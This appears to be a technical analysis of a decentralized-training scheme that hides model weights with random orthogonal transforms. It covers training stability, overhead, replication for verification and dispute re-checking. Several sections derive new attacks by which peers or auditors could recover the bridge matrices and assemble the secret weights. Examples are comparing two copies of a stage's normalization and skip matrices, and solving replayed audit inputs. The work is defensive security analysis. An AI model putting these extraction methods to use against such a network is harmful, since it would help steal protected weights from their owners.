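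During training, the weights themselves change between copies, so the calculation becomes less exact. The normalization matrices may still reveal the bridge, because they appear to change only through the transforms. The network could prevent this by multiplying each matrix by a new random rotation at every step, which preserves lengths. It has no equally simple solution for a model in service, whose weights don't change.

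### Why rotations, and why not Adam

Any invertible matrix would cancel out in exact arithmetic, but computers round, and a matrix that stretches some directions more than others magnifies the rounding errors. The condition number κ, which is the matrix's greatest stretch divided by its smallest, measures this effect. Long and colleagues derive a bound on the error after n transforms that grows roughly as $\kappa^n$. Even κ = 1.01 gives a factor above 10⁴³ after 10,000 transforms. Orthogonal matrices have κ = 1, and for them the bound grows only in proportion to n. Their inverses are also trivial to compute, since each inverse is the matrix's transpose.

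The network draws the matrices from the Haar distribution, which makes every orthogonal matrix equally likely, so an attacker has no reason to guess one over another. In tests on random weights, the transformed weights had almost no correlation with the originals. But when a rotation T changes W to TW, the lengths of W's columns and the angles between them stay the same.

Training complicates this because gradients do not generally transform the same way as weights. If the weights change from W to WT, their gradient changes from G to $G(T^{-1})^\top$. For an orthogonal T this equals GT, so a step of plain gradient descent has the same effect before the transform as after it. Momentum, a running average of past gradients, can be multiplied by T in the same way. Muon, an optimizer that evens out the strength of the different directions in that average before using it, also works, because multiplying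 its input by T multiplies its output by T.

The same multiplication does not work for the squared gradients that Adam and AdamW also average. For example, the gradients (1, 1) and (1, −1) both have squares (1, 1), but after a 45-degree rotation, one has squares (0, 2) and the other (2, 0). Squaring removes the signs, so the correct rotated values can't be recovered from the stored average. Pluralis-8B used AdamW, so adding boundary transforms to such a run would mean changing the optimizer or losing part of its accumulated state at every step.

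Even momentum is difficult to use when the transforms are not orthogonal. To reproduce ordinary training exactly, a stage would have to store the product of all past transforms, and a peer could use that product to undo them.

### How well the model keeps working

Long and colleagues first tested whether rounding damages a model. They applied 10,000 orthogonal transforms each to Qwen-2.5-0.5B, which has about half a billion weights, and Llama-3.2-1B, which has about one billion. After each transform, they measured perplexity on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and how much the predicted word probabilities had changed. With 32-bit numbers, perplexity changed by less than 0.01. With the common 16-bit formats, rounding errors built up until the models were unusable.

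To fix this, the peer keeps a high-precision copy of the weights on disk, applies each transform to that copy, and loads a rounded version onto its graphics card. Errors from that rounding therefore never accumulate. With this change, both models remained stable in every format. At one transform every 30 seconds, 10,000 transforms cover only three and a half days, and a model in service for a year would go through about a million. The error bound suggests that the high-precision copy would easily remain accurate enough over a year, but the experiment did not run that long.

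The training experiments used three sizes of GPT-2, an older language model, with a modernized architecture and the Muon optimizer. Each model trained on 1.9 billion tokens of web text, with a transform every half a million tokens, about 3,800 in all. The final losses were as follows.

| Transforms | GPT-2 | GPT-2 Medium | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.28 | 3.26 | 3.16 |
| Orthogonal | 3.27 | 3.26 | 3.17 |
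| Stretching by up to about 1% | 3.28 | 3.26 | 3.16 |
| Stretching by up to about 10% | 3.66 | 3.74 | 4.48 |
| Stretching by up to about 65% | 5.09 | 5.01 | 5.13 |

Orthogonal transforms made no visible difference to training, but strong stretching ruined it. The result is convincing for the optimizer and small models tested. Applying one transform every 100 training steps added 1.6% to training time and less than 1% to memory use.

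The overhead at inference, when the model answers queries, depends more on the setup. Long and colleagues report a 3% increase in latency for Llama-3.2-1B with a transform every 30 seconds. They also report that one transform takes about 0.05 seconds on an A100, a data-center graphics card, which is only 0.17% of the interval. The 3% figure would be consistent with transforming all 16 of the model's layers one after another, since 16 × 0.05 = 0.8 seconds, or 2.7% of the interval. Stages that apply their transforms in parallel would lose less time. Generating the random matrix takes almost all of the 0.05 seconds, and a peer could do it in advance.

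The extra matrices for normalization and skip connections take about 10% more graphics memory. Bandwidth use rises by only an estimated 0.1%, but that figure depends on a fast connection and many batches between transforms. For this model, a transform is a matrix of 2,048 by 2,048 numbers. At four bytes per number, sending it over a 200-megabit-per-second connection takes 0.7 seconds, or about 2% of a 30-second interval. The transform's size grows with the square of the model's width. At a width of 8,192, sending one would take 11 seconds, so a large model on home connections would have to change its weights less often.

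### Training the mismatched copies to fit

An attacker who has collected every stage, but at times when their transforms don't match, can still use the copies as a starting point for training. To measure how much training this saves, Long and colleagues treated each layer of Llama-3.2-1B as a stage and broke the match at every boundary, using both Meta's published weights and a version they had trained themselves. The mismatched models started with perplexities above 60,000, about as bad as random weights. They then trained these models on web text and compared the number of tokens needed with the number needed to train from scratch.

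Reaching a perplexity of 20 took at least 60% of the compute needed from scratch. Reaching 17, which the from-scratch model reached after 20 billion tokens, took about 80%. The copies therefore save the attacker some compute, but the share saved shrinks as the attacker aims for a better model. By this measure the excludability ratio is at least 0.6, well above the 0.1 that they consider sufficient.

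However, the ratio depends on the best attack, and this one has an obvious weakness. It trains every weight, even though the copied weights are correct and only the bridge matrices are missing. An attacker could freeze the copied weights and train only the bridge matrices. A 16-layer model has 15 of them, with 63 million numbers in total, about a twentieth of the model. *Keys in the Weights* (2025) notes that researchers can join even separately trained networks if they first train a small connector between them. Here an exact connector is certain to exist. Long and colleagues report no test of this attack, so the 60% describes one way of using the copies and is a poor guide to the most efficient one.

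The experiment also broke the match at all 15 boundaries. Pluralis-8B had seven stages, so it had only six boundaries, each with consecutive intact layers on either side. Long and colleagues found that a model with only a few mismatched boundaries learned best at a learning rate typical of fine-tuning, while one with many needed a rate closer to those used for training from scratch. This suggests that a few breaks are easier to repair, though they don't report how much compute that would take.

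### Attacks on other ways of hiding weights

Nobody outside Pluralis appears to have published an attack on this scheme. Researchers have broken several related schemes, most of which protect a model on a customer's phone or computer. In these designs, a protected part of the processor disguises the weights, sends them to an ordinary graphics chip for the heavy multiplication, and corrects the result. The correction runs on every query, so it has to take little computation. Designers therefore chose lightweight disguises, such as shuffling a matrix's columns, rescaling them or adding a simple mask.

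*Game of Arrows* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) defeated some of these disguises with an attack called ArrowMatch and proposed a stronger one, ArrowCloak. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) then described how to break ArrowCloak by exploiting the simple structure of its mask. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) attacked every combination of shuffling, rescaling, sparse masks and low-rank masks (masks confined to a few directions). *SLIM* (Wang, Guan and colleagues) also judges the efficient schemes in this field insecure and the secure ones slow.

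Zhou and colleagues' Collapse attack matters most here because it works on disguises that change over time. The attacker records several versions of the same weights and finds which columns correspond. With four aligned versions, the attacker can separate out the low-rank masks. The attacker then compares the result with the public model the secret one was developed from, and fine-tunes the result on at most 1% of the original training data. This produced close substitutes for models of up to 1.5 billion weights. Changing the disguise often helped the attacker, because each change gave another set of equations about the same weights. The two copies of one stage help an attacker on an Unextractable Protocol Model for the same reason.

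Collapse itself would probably fail against Pluralis's scheme, because it depends on columns keeping their directions, and a full random rotation changes them. The scheme can use such rotations because neighboring weights cancel them, so no machine has to correct the result of every query. A model trained from scratch also has no public predecessor for the attacker to compare it with.

The closest comparison is a scheme by Yukhimchuk and colleagues that uses orthogonal matrices to hide a customer's text from the server running the model. They tried to recover the secret rotation by aligning the rotated weights with the public originals. Their stronger attack multiplied each layer's query and key matrices, which canceled the layer's rotation and let the attacker combine evidence from all layers. The attacks' accuracy fell to near random guessing as the customer fine-tuned the model. A network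 that trains from scratch is safer still against this method, but one that lightly fine-tunes a public model could be exposed.

Yukhimchuk and colleagues also warn that rotations leave lengths, distances and attention scores visible, and that known inputs might permit stronger attacks. This weakens the argument that an attacker faces infinitely many solutions, which only helps the defender if all of them look equally plausible. *Good-Enough LLM Obfuscation (GELO)* (2026) makes a similar point about disguised activations. If the activations were normally distributed, an observer could not single out the right solution, but activations from real text contain correlations that a trained attacker might exploit.

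### What the scheme takes for granted

Long and colleagues ran all their experiments on single machines that simulated a network. They did not test how the transforms behave when peers drop out halfway through a step, or whether an attacker could learn something from a machine's timing or memory use. They describe a transform step with one machine on each side of a boundary. In a real network, all the replicas on both sides would have to receive the same matrix and switch at the same moment, or their signals would no longer match.

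The scheme also makes the model harder to examine. Outsiders can still test its behavior by sending it queries, but they can't study how its layers work together. Even if a peer is allowed to inspect its own stage and trains a detector for some harmful pattern in the activations, the detector stops working when the next transform changes the coordinates, unless the peer updates it with the same matrix. No outside authority can disable the weights either. To compensate, Long and colleagues suggest that a varied group of participants monitor the model and enforce rules on its use, and that the network continuously publish evaluation results. These measures could catch bad behavior that shows up in the model's answers, but they can't replace examining the weights when the concern is behavior that hasn't appeared yet.

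The security analysis also assumes that work verification keeps every peer's activations valid, and the secrecy of the weights partly depends on this. A peer that could send arbitrary activations might send the same signal through a boundary at two different times and work out the bridge matrix from the results. A peer that chose its own transforms could pick the identity every time, which would leave its boundary unchanged but still look correct from outside. Having both sides of a boundary contribute a random matrix would prevent this second attack, as long as one side is honest.

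Long and colleagues mention using a stage's other replicas to catch cheats. But R, the number of replicas, enters the extraction formula in the same place as p, so every replica added for checking also improves the attacker's odds of extracting the model.

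## How far does replication for verification weaken non-extractability?

The extraction formula determines how much an extra replica helps the attacker, but Long and colleagues give no worked values for it. The probabilities below are new calculations from that formula and a lemma in the SENTINEL paper. The example is still a network of 20 stages with ten replicas each, an attacker who controls 1% of all peers, and a transform step every 30 seconds. At that rate, a million steps take 347 days, or about a year of service.

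### Doubling the replicas

Over that year, the attacker has about 2 chances in a million of catching all 20 stages within one window of three steps. With 20 replicas per stage instead of 10, the chance rises to about 12%.

| Holders per stage | How a network might get there | Chance of extraction in a million steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | No extra holders | 0.0002% |
| 11 | One outside auditor at each step | 0.001% |
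| 13 | A committee of three at each step | 0.02% |
| 15 | Half as many replicas again | 0.2% |
| 20 | A duplicate of every replica | 12% |
| 25 | Five committees of three at each step | 95% |

The rise is steep because the attacker must meet every stage in the same window. Doubling R raises its chance of meeting a given stage in a window from 26% to 45%, a factor of only 1.74, but over 20 stages that compounds to a factor of about 64,000. The shorter approximation, $(T-2)(3pR)^S$, doesn't work here because it gives an impossible probability of 37 for 20 replicas.

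The table assumes that the attacker keeps 1% of the pool however many replicas the network runs. If the extra replicas come from honest newcomers and the attacker buys no new machines, the pool doubles, p falls to 0.5%, and the chance of extraction stays at about 2 in a million. The risk rises when the network fills more places from the same pool of applicants. In an open network, it's hard to tell whether extra replicas come from honest newcomers, because an attacker can answer a call for more peers as readily as anyone else.

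The network can also keep R at ten and have the existing replicas check each other. This gives the weights to nobody new, but the replicas spend time repeating work. If they repeat a fraction q of all tasks, useful throughput falls to 1/(1 + q) of its original value, or half if they repeat every task. Dolatabadi and colleagues list 6,483 tokens a second for full duplication and 12,966 for their own method. The first figure is exactly half the second, so it looks calculated rather than measured, though the arithmetic is correct.

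Most of the increase in extraction risk in the table therefore comes from duplicating every task and then adding machines to recover the lost speed. Repeating one task in ten reduces throughput by 9%. One extra replica per stage makes up for this and raises the yearly chance of extraction from 2 to 10 in a million. At a 1% attacker share, spot checks add almost no extraction risk.

### How many replicas an honest verdict needs

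If the replicas of a stage settle disputes by voting, more than half of them have to be honest, and that sets a floor under R. Dolatabadi and colleagues prove a guarantee of this kind. Let b be the number of the attacker's machines among the RS places in the network. If the network assigns peers to stages at random and

$$b \le \frac{RS}{2}-S\sqrt{\frac{R}{2}\ln\frac{S}{\epsilon}},$$

then with probability at least 1 − ε every stage has fewer than R/2 dishonest replicas. Dividing by RS turns this into a condition on the attacker's share:

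$$p \le \frac12-\sqrt{\frac{\ln(S/\epsilon)}{2R}}.$$

For 20 stages and a 99% guarantee, the lemma asks for 16 replicas at an attacker share of 1% and 24 at a share of 10%. It is a safe bound but a loose one. It also asks for 16 replicas when there are no attackers at all, and in that case one would do. The exact chance that a given stage lacks an honest majority is a binomial sum,

$$\sum_{k\ge R/2}\binom{R}{k}p^k(1-p)^{R-k},$$

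and for all 20 stages to be sound with 99% probability, it must not exceed about 0.05%. That takes far fewer replicas.

Some checks need only one honest replica per stage, because a referee can settle a disagreement by checking one small step of the computation. One honest replica then wins against any number of dishonest ones, and the condition becomes $p^R \le 0.05\%$. Each chance of extraction in the next table is for a million steps with the number of replicas to its left.

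| Attacker's share | Replicas for an honest majority | Chance of extraction | Replicas for one honest member | Chance of extraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3 | Negligible | 2 | Negligible |
| 3% | 5 | 0.2% | 3 | 0.00004% |
| 5% | 7 | Near certain | 3 | 0.2% |
| 10% | 11 | Near certain | 4 | Near certain |

By the published formula, replication for verification is easily compatible with non-extractability when the attacker controls a small share of the pool, but the two conflict once that share reaches somewhere between 3% and 5%. At 5%, with seven replicas, the attacker has an even chance of extracting the weights after one day. Refereed disputes raise the threshold to somewhere between 5% and 10%. The SENTINEL experiments typically make 25% to 37.5% of the workers malicious, well above the share at which, by this formula, the weights would no longer be secret.

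An honest replica can detect faulty work only by repeating it. If all seven replicas of a stage process every batch, the stage runs at the speed of one machine. A more efficient arrangement sends each batch to two replicas and uses the rest only when those two disagree. A cheating replica then escapes detection only if the other one is an accomplice, which happens about one time in twenty if attackers control 5% of the machines. The full group's vote must still be reliable, so the minimum R doesn't change, but routine checking takes up only half the stage's throughput, or less with spot checks.

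Splitting the model into more stages helps keep the weights unextractable when work is replicated for verification. As the number of stages S grows, the number of replicas needed for a sound vote grows slowly, while an attacker's chance of obtaining every stage in one window shrinks exponentially.

With 40 stages, seven replicas are still enough at a 5% share, and the yearly chance of extraction falls from near certainty to about 6%. However, every batch crosses twice as many home connections, and a model can't have more stages than layers.

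### What the formulas assume

The lemma covers a single random assignment, but the extraction formula is for a network that reshuffles every peer at every step. Applying both to the same network means redrawing the majorities a million times a year. With seven replicas and an attacker with a 5% share, at least one stage would lack an honest majority in about 3,900 of those steps. For a 99% chance that every stage keeps an honest majority all year, the network needs 11 replicas if the attacker has a 1% share, 17 at 3% and 23 at 5%. With those replica counts, the chance of extraction is 10 in a million at a 1% share and near certain at 3% and 5%.

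Reshuffling at every step also makes extraction look easy. Suppose instead that the network reassigns peers once a day, and that the joining delay stops an attacker from combining stages across a change. The attacker then has to hold all 20 stages at once, and gets 365 tries a year instead of a million. The chance of extraction within a year falls from near certainty to about one in 70 million for the 5% attacker facing seven replicas, and to 18% for the 10% attacker facing 11 replicas.

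Slow reassignment weakens verification, though. The 5% attacker still controls some stage's vote for about 32 hours a year in total, but in one or two day-long stretches instead of thousands of half-minute ones, and a day is plenty of time to ruin a training run.

Treating overlapping windows as independent matters much less. Counting only windows that don't overlap gives a lower bound on the probability, and adding up the probabilities for all windows gives an upper bound. For 20 replicas and a 1% share, the true probability is between 4% and 13%.

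A bigger problem is the size of the waiting pool. Long and colleagues assume that the pool is much larger than the number of places, so that each place is an independent draw. If nobody is waiting, an attacker with 1% of a 400-place network has four machines. These can visit at most 12 stages in three steps, so the 12% in the first table is really zero. Visiting 20 stages in three steps takes at least seven machines, which at 1% means a pool of 700 peers. If the joining delay keeps each machine to one stage per window, it takes 20 machines and a pool of 2,000.

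Placement is also not random in practice. Avraham and colleagues describe how Agora's Authorizer sends each newcomer to a stage that needs capacity, because the stage with the fewest resources limits the speed of the whole run. This keeps the stages balanced, but an attacker can exploit it. If several peers leave one stage together, the next arrivals go there, and an attacker with machines ready could take most of the vacancies. Neither the binomial sums nor the lemma covers that case.

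### Holders who come back

The published formula also does not account for what a party can compute once it has held the same stage twice. Comparing the two copies' ordinary weights gives an exact bridge matrix only after training has ended, but the stage's normalization and skip matrices may also give one during training. The derivation below is based on Long and colleagues' update rules, and nobody appears to have demonstrated it as an attack.

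Each stage keeps a matrix for normalization, written here as N to distinguish it from the skip matrix Q. At every transform step, N changes by the inverse of the transform at the stage's left boundary:

$$N(t)=T_{i-1}(t)^{-1}\,N(t-1).$$

Applying the rule repeatedly from time t to a later time t′ gives

$$N(t')=\left(T_{i-1}(t+1)\cdots T_{i-1}(t')\right)^{-1}N(t)=B_{i-1}^{-1}\,N(t),$$

where $B_{i-1}$ is the bridge matrix for that boundary. Someone with both copies can solve for it:

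$$B_{i-1}=N(t)\,N(t')^{-1}.$$

The skip matrix then gives up the other boundary. Its own update rule implies $Q(t')=B_{i-1}^{-1}\,Q(t)\,B_i$, so

$$B_i=Q(t)^{-1}\,B_{i-1}\,Q(t').$$

During training, this is exact only if N and Q stay unchanged, which seems to be the intended design. Fresh random rotations of N would prevent the first calculation but preserve the relation between the two boundaries, so a holder who learned one bridge matrix some other way could still calculate the neighboring one.

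An auditor must receive N and Q to re-execute a stage. If it audits the same stage twice, it can therefore join copies of the neighboring stages that accomplices took at the time of either audit. The joining delay doesn't prevent this. It may even help the attacker, because Long and colleagues expect that when few peers are waiting, returning machines will probably get their old places back. An attacker who returns to the same place has a harder time collecting new stages but gets a second copy of a stage it already copied.

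The replica counts that looked safe in the earlier table protect much less against an attacker that can join neighboring pairs in this way.

| Attacker's share | Replicas | Reassignments to an even chance | At one every 30 seconds | At one a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3 | 3,800 | 31 hours | 10 years |
| 3% | 5 | 165 | 83 minutes | 5 months |
| 5% | 7 | 35 | 17 minutes | 5 weeks |
| 10% | 11 | 5 | 3 minutes | 5 days |

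These values are rough because they treat the 19 pairs as independent, but they differ greatly from the published formula. Against this attacker, doubling R from 10 to 20 at a 1% share cuts the wait from about 360 reassignments to about 100. That is a factor of less than four, compared with 64,000 in the published formula. Secrecy depends less on the number of replicas checking the work and more on how often anyone changes stage. The attack also works without a large waiting pool. Two machines in a full network of 200 places would have an even chance of success after about 660 reassignments.

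Auditors who rotate between stages are the worst case. Suppose the network exempts them from the joining delay so that they can start work at once. An auditor that starts at stage 1 and moves to the next stage at every step is present for each transform that separates one copy from the next. After 20 steps, or ten minutes, it can fit together its copies of all 20 stages.

With the delay in force, a lone auditor never holds two neighbors close enough together, and returning to them doesn't help it. Standard test inputs would, though. If the same text passes through the network during its audit of stage i and again during its later audit of stage i + 1, it sees the same activations in two coordinate systems:

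$$X_i(t')=X_i(t)\,B_i.$$

When a model is in service, its underlying weights are fixed, and an attacker can solve this equation for $B_i$ once the text supplies at least as many independent activations as the model's width. Long and colleagues analyze this equation and consider repeated inputs impractical to arrange because the network routes its traffic at random. That is reasonable for ordinary traffic, but a fixed set of audit questions would give the attacker those repeated inputs, so auditors should use samples of real traffic and never a shared test set.

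### Auditors who stay with one stage

The obvious remedy is to assign each auditor permanently to one stage. The auditor can check that stage any number of times and compute every bridge matrix at its two boundaries, but it never receives the neighboring stages' weights. To assemble the model, an attacker would need an auditor or a replica at each of the 20 stages.

This only works if the network recognizes a returning auditor. Agora's credential, as Avraham and colleagues describe it, binds an identity to a public key and an expiry time, and other peers can check the Authorizer's signature on it without contacting the Authorizer. The signature proves that a key was admitted, but not that two keys belong to different people, and an owner who can register again under a new key gets a new stage. With random placement, about 72 registrations would cover all 20 stages. Requiring a large deposit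 for each registration, or checking legal identity, would make this harder but would somewhat reduce the openness that protocol learning is supposed to offer.

Fixed auditors also require the network to keep spare capacity at every stage, because an auditor assigned to stage 4 can't help when stage 9 has a backlog. If dishonest auditors get a majority at some stage, no reshuffle removes them. The stage's peers will also learn who checks them and may offer those auditors a share of the proceeds from cheating. When an auditor leaves, its replacement becomes a new holder, and the old auditor may keep its copy. That copy includes an N and a Q, which become useful again if the same owner gets back into the stage.

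The operator could supply the fixed auditors itself. Dolatabadi and colleagues already recommend keeping at least one trusted worker at every stage, though they do so to stabilize the start of training and protect against dropouts. In their example, a 40-stage network has eight workers per stage, and the operator controls one of them. If that worker only audited, it could repeat at most a seventh of the other seven workers' work. By the rule for spot checks, a deposit of a little more than six times what a peer saves by cheating would then make cheating unprofitable. Every stage would be certain to have an honest checker, and outsiders would hold no more of the model than before.

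But the operator would then hold all the stages, so the network would lose the strongest form of non-extractability, in which nobody has the full set. It could keep that property by giving each stage's audit to a different organization that has a contract and a reputation to lose. The scheme would then depend on 20 known parties not pooling their copies, and the probabilities in the tables are little help in judging whether they would.

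## Can past work be re-checked after the weights have been transformed?

A referee can settle a disagreement between replicas by checking one small step, but only if the replicas can still reproduce that step. Boundary transforms make the step difficult to reproduce, because the weights a stage used a minute ago no longer exist in the same form. Gensyn, a company building a network for machine learning on untrusted computers, has worked out in detail how the referee operates for models whose weights are not secret.

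### Narrowing a dispute to one operator

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud et al., 2025) adapts a method called refereed delegation to neural networks. A client gives the same task to two or more providers and accepts the result if they agree. If they disagree, there must be a first operation where they had the same inputs but reported different outputs, and a referee only has to find and run that operation.

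In a long training task, each provider saves checkpoints of its weights and optimizer state at intervals and sends the referee a hash of each one, a short fingerprint that changes if any number in the checkpoint changes. The referee finds the first checkpoint where the providers' hashes differ. The providers then rerun the interval just before it with more closely spaced checkpoints, and repeat this until they have narrowed the disagreement to one training step. With 20 checkpoints per round, a provider reruns less than 6% of the task but stores a few hundred gigabytes for a model with 8 billion parameters. With 100 checkpoints, it reruns about 1% and stores a few terabytes.

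A single training step contains many operators, such as matrix multiplications and additions. Each provider hashes the inputs and outputs of every operator and combines the hashes in a Merkle tree, whose top hash commits the provider to all of them. The referee compares the two providers' lists of hashes and stops at the first operator whose entries differ. If the providers disagree about which operator belongs there, the referee checks the agreed description of the model. If they disagree about an input, only an honest provider can use its tree to prove where that input came from. The referee has to run the operator itself only when the inputs match but the outputs differ.

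The referee reaches the right result as long as at least one provider is honest. If every provider reports a different false result, the referee exposes all but one of them and accepts the remaining false result. If they all report the same false result, no dispute arises.

### What the replicas and the referee see

In a protocol-learning network, the providers would be replicas of one stage, and the task might be a single batch. Each replica needs the stage's complete weights exactly as the suspected peer used them, and the optimizer state if the dispute is about a weight update.

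The referee needs far less, apparently only a hash of the model's initial parameters, so a network could keep the parameters themselves from it. Arun and colleagues assume that the referee has the parameters, which are only random numbers when training starts from scratch but would be the finished weights for a model in service.

To run a disputed operator, the referee receives that operator's inputs, and in a matrix multiplication one of these is usually a weight matrix. At a width of 8,192, a square matrix has 67 million entries, or about 1% of a stage with 6 billion weights. Arun and colleagues note that the parties can split an operator further. If A holds the activations and W the weights, one entry of their product is

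$$C_{jk}=\sum_m A_{jm}W_{mk}.$$

A referee checking that entry needs one row of A and one column of W, provided that the replicas have committed to each column separately. At this width, the row and column together take up about 66 kilobytes, compared with 268 megabytes for the full weight matrix alone.

The choice of referee also affects secrecy. Gensyn's *Verde*, a short summary of the method, suggests using a jury of verifiers or a smart contract (a program that runs on a blockchain) as the referee. Anyone can read what the parties send to a contract on a public blockchain, so the weights disclosed there would stay public permanently.

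### The price of identical arithmetic

Comparing hashes works only if honest replicas produce exactly the same bits. Replicas on graphics cards normally don't, because the cards add numbers in different orders and so round differently. The referee would then stop at the first harmless rounding difference and might never reach the false result.

Arun and colleagues therefore built RepOps, a library of operators that always add numbers in the same order. In a matrix multiplication, a card can still calculate many entries of the product at once, but it must add the terms within each entry in a fixed order. This leaves part of the card's capacity unused. They measured the following increases in running time over ordinary software.

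| Model | Graphics card | Inference | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | A100, 40 GB | 58% | 67% |
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | T4, 16 GB | 218% | 374% |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | A100, 80 GB | 98% | 126% (light fine-tuning only) |

Two replicas that train the smaller model on A100s therefore use about 3.3 times the computing time of one ordinary run. Spot checks reduce this, but a peer that could be checked on any batch has to use the slower arithmetic for all of them, so repeating 5% of the work still brings the total to about 1.75 times an ordinary run. Arun and colleagues estimate that cryptographic proofs require at least 10,000 times as much computation as the work being proved, although *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports a much faster proof system for inference.

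RepOps works with 32-bit numbers on a single card, and Arun and colleagues left pipeline parallelism to future work. The single-card limit matters less here because a peer usually runs its whole stage on one card. The transforms are a bigger problem because Long and colleagues apply them in 64-bit arithmetic to limit rounding errors. RepOps would need reproducible 64-bit operators before replicas could compare hashes of their transformed weights.

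Re-checking may not require exact agreement. Yao, Su and colleagues (2025), in *TAO*, measured how much each operator's results differ between four types of graphics card, and tripled those differences to set tolerances. Peers can then run standard software, with settings that added 0.3% to the latency of an 8-billion-parameter model. Disputes took 11 to 13 rounds when each round halved the computation still in dispute, and the challenger had to do 0.39 to 1.24 times the computation of a forward pass. In their tests, no attack changed a model's prediction while staying within the measured tolerances.

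The drawback is a weaker guarantee. If a disputed output falls within the worst-case rounding error for its operator, a committee decides by vote, which is reliable only if more than half of its members are honest. Every committee member also receives the operator's weights. That does no harm in TAO, which Yao and colleagues designed for public models, but in a protocol-learning network it would give those weights to participants who didn't already hold them.

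### Evidence that has to survive

Gensyn's own applications also avoid the problem of secret weights. Its Reproducible Execution Environment, which Ortega, Decker and Boneville describe in *Introducing REE*, runs more than 40 open-source models and issues a receipt for each answer. Another party verifies a receipt by rerunning the whole job on its own hardware, and can do so months later because anyone can download the same weights.

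Training can also be checked later. Gensyn's *Verde Verification System In Production* describes an arrangement that takes less compute, in which one provider does all the training and stores checkpoints, and a verifier later replays a randomly chosen interval. However, the trainer must give the verifier the old weights, which boundary transforms are meant to make useless.

Suppose a peer falsifies an output at transform step t and another replica disputes it ten steps later. To check the output by re-execution, someone needs the stage's weights from step t. Peers already discard the transforms, so if they also overwrite their old weights, the hashes from step t remain but nobody can reproduce the values that were hashed.

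Keeping occasional checkpoints doesn't solve this. In Verde, a provider can recover the states between two checkpoints by repeating the training. If the weights are also transformed, it would have to repeat every transform between the checkpoints too. It would therefore need to keep those transforms, and their product is the bridge matrix.

The transform step also needs checking. A transform completely changes the hash of a weight matrix, so a dishonest peer could swap in different weights during this step and commit to those. To rule this out, replicas would have to include the multiplication $V(t+1)=V(t)\,T(t+1)$ in the computation they commit to. If they disagreed about that multiplication, the referee would receive both the old weights and the transform, unless the parties split the operator down to single entries.

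### Running the old input again

For a model in service, the network could try to avoid archives by running the old text through the current weights. This has the same weakness as a fixed set of audit questions. When a text crosses a boundary at step t and again at a later step t′, its two signals differ only by the transforms applied in between:

$$X_i(t')=X_i(t)\,T(t+1)\cdots T(t')=X_i(t)\,B.$$

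An attacker that has recorded both signals can solve for the bridge matrix B. The solution is unique if $X_i(t)$, which has one row per token, has full column rank, meaning as many independent rows as the model's width:

$$B=X_i(t)^{+}X_i(t').$$

The plus sign stands for the pseudo-inverse, which equals the ordinary inverse when the matrix is square and invertible. Two tokens are enough in the earlier example with matrices of two rows and columns. One produces the signal (2, 3) before the transforms and (2, −3) after them, and another produces (2, 1) and then (2, −1). Solving for B gives

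$$B=\begin{pmatrix}2&3\\2&1\end{pmatrix}^{-1}\begin{pmatrix}2&-3\\2&-1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&-1\end{pmatrix},$$

which is the correct bridge. Llama-3.2-1B has a width of 2,048, and the batches in Long and colleagues' overhead estimates have 4,096 tokens, so one replayed batch could be enough.

With fewer independent rows, many matrices fit the equation, and Long and colleagues expect a good solution only when the rank is close to full. This may protect less than it seems to, because any matrix that fits also converts every linear combination of the recorded signals correctly. If other text produces signals in mostly the same directions, the attacker doesn't need the rest of B.

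Long and colleagues consider natural repetitions unlikely because the network routes traffic at random. To force one, an attacker would have to hold a stage at or before the boundary at both times and send the same made-up signal through each time. Long and colleagues would compare each peer's activations with its earlier ones and with those of other replicas, and they expect to expel the attacker before it could return.

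Neither answer holds if the protocol replays old inputs for audit. Repeated inputs are then routine and the signals are genuine, so checking the signals' distribution would reveal nothing wrong. The attacker doesn't need to send false signals or hold an extra stage. It can recognize a replay without being told, because rotations preserve the length of each token's signal and the angles between these signals.

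How soon this happens depends on the audit rate. Suppose an attacker recorded 1,000 batches while it held stage i, and now holds one of the ten replicas of stage i + 1. If the network replays one old batch in a hundred, it will replay about ten of the recorded batches, and on average one of those will reach the attacker's machine. The attacker can then use the bridge matrix from that batch to join its old copy of stage i to its current copy of stage i + 1.

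The replay is an incomplete check because the old and new outputs are in different coordinates, so the auditor can't compare them directly. Without the bridge matrix, the auditor can compare only lengths and angles, and a saboteur who rotated a correct output would pass. During training, the comparison fails altogether because the underlying weights have changed. Running old inputs through archived weights avoids both problems, but it requires distributing the old weights again.

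### The cost of a dispute period

Suppose that the network archives every stage for w transform steps and gives the archived weights to later auditors. Without archives, Long and colleagues' formula gives an attacker three steps in which to obtain every stage. The archives keep weights from any given moment available for w steps longer. Replacing 3 with w + 3 gives a chance of extraction of

$$1-\left(1-\left(1-(1-p)^{(w+3)R}\right)^S\right)^{T-w-2}.$$

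For 20 stages, ten replicas, an attacker with 1% of the peers and a transform every 30 seconds, the results are as follows.

| Dispute period | Chance of extraction in a million steps | Time to an even chance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0002% | 320,000 years |
| 1 step | 0.025% | 2,600 years |
| 2 steps | 0.9% | 77 years |
| 5 steps | 99.9% | 34 days |
| 10 steps | Near certain | 3 hours |

These figures are upper estimates because they assume that everyone who fills a place during the dispute period receives whichever archived version the attacker needs. In practice, there would be fewer auditors, and they would receive only the version in dispute. If exactly one new auditor per stage received the weights from each step, the yearly chance would be about 0.001%, however long the dispute period lasted.

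A long dispute period is still dangerous if anyone can demand an audit. In a typical three-step window, this attacker meets about five of the 20 stages. It could complain about the other 15 stages' work from that window and hope the network picks one of the attacker's machines as the auditor. With 1% of the peers, it needs about 100 complaints per stage, or 1,500 in all. It would lose a deposit on each complaint about honest work, but a valuable model might be worth the money. In a five-minute dispute period, 1,500 complaints would be easy to notice, but over a day they would arrive at only about one a minute. The network could prevent most of this by allowing only one outside audit per stage and step.

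The estimates also don't account for holders who return. After a single dispute, an auditor with both an archived and a current copy of a stage is in the same position as a returning holder.

### Faster verdicts and fewer copies

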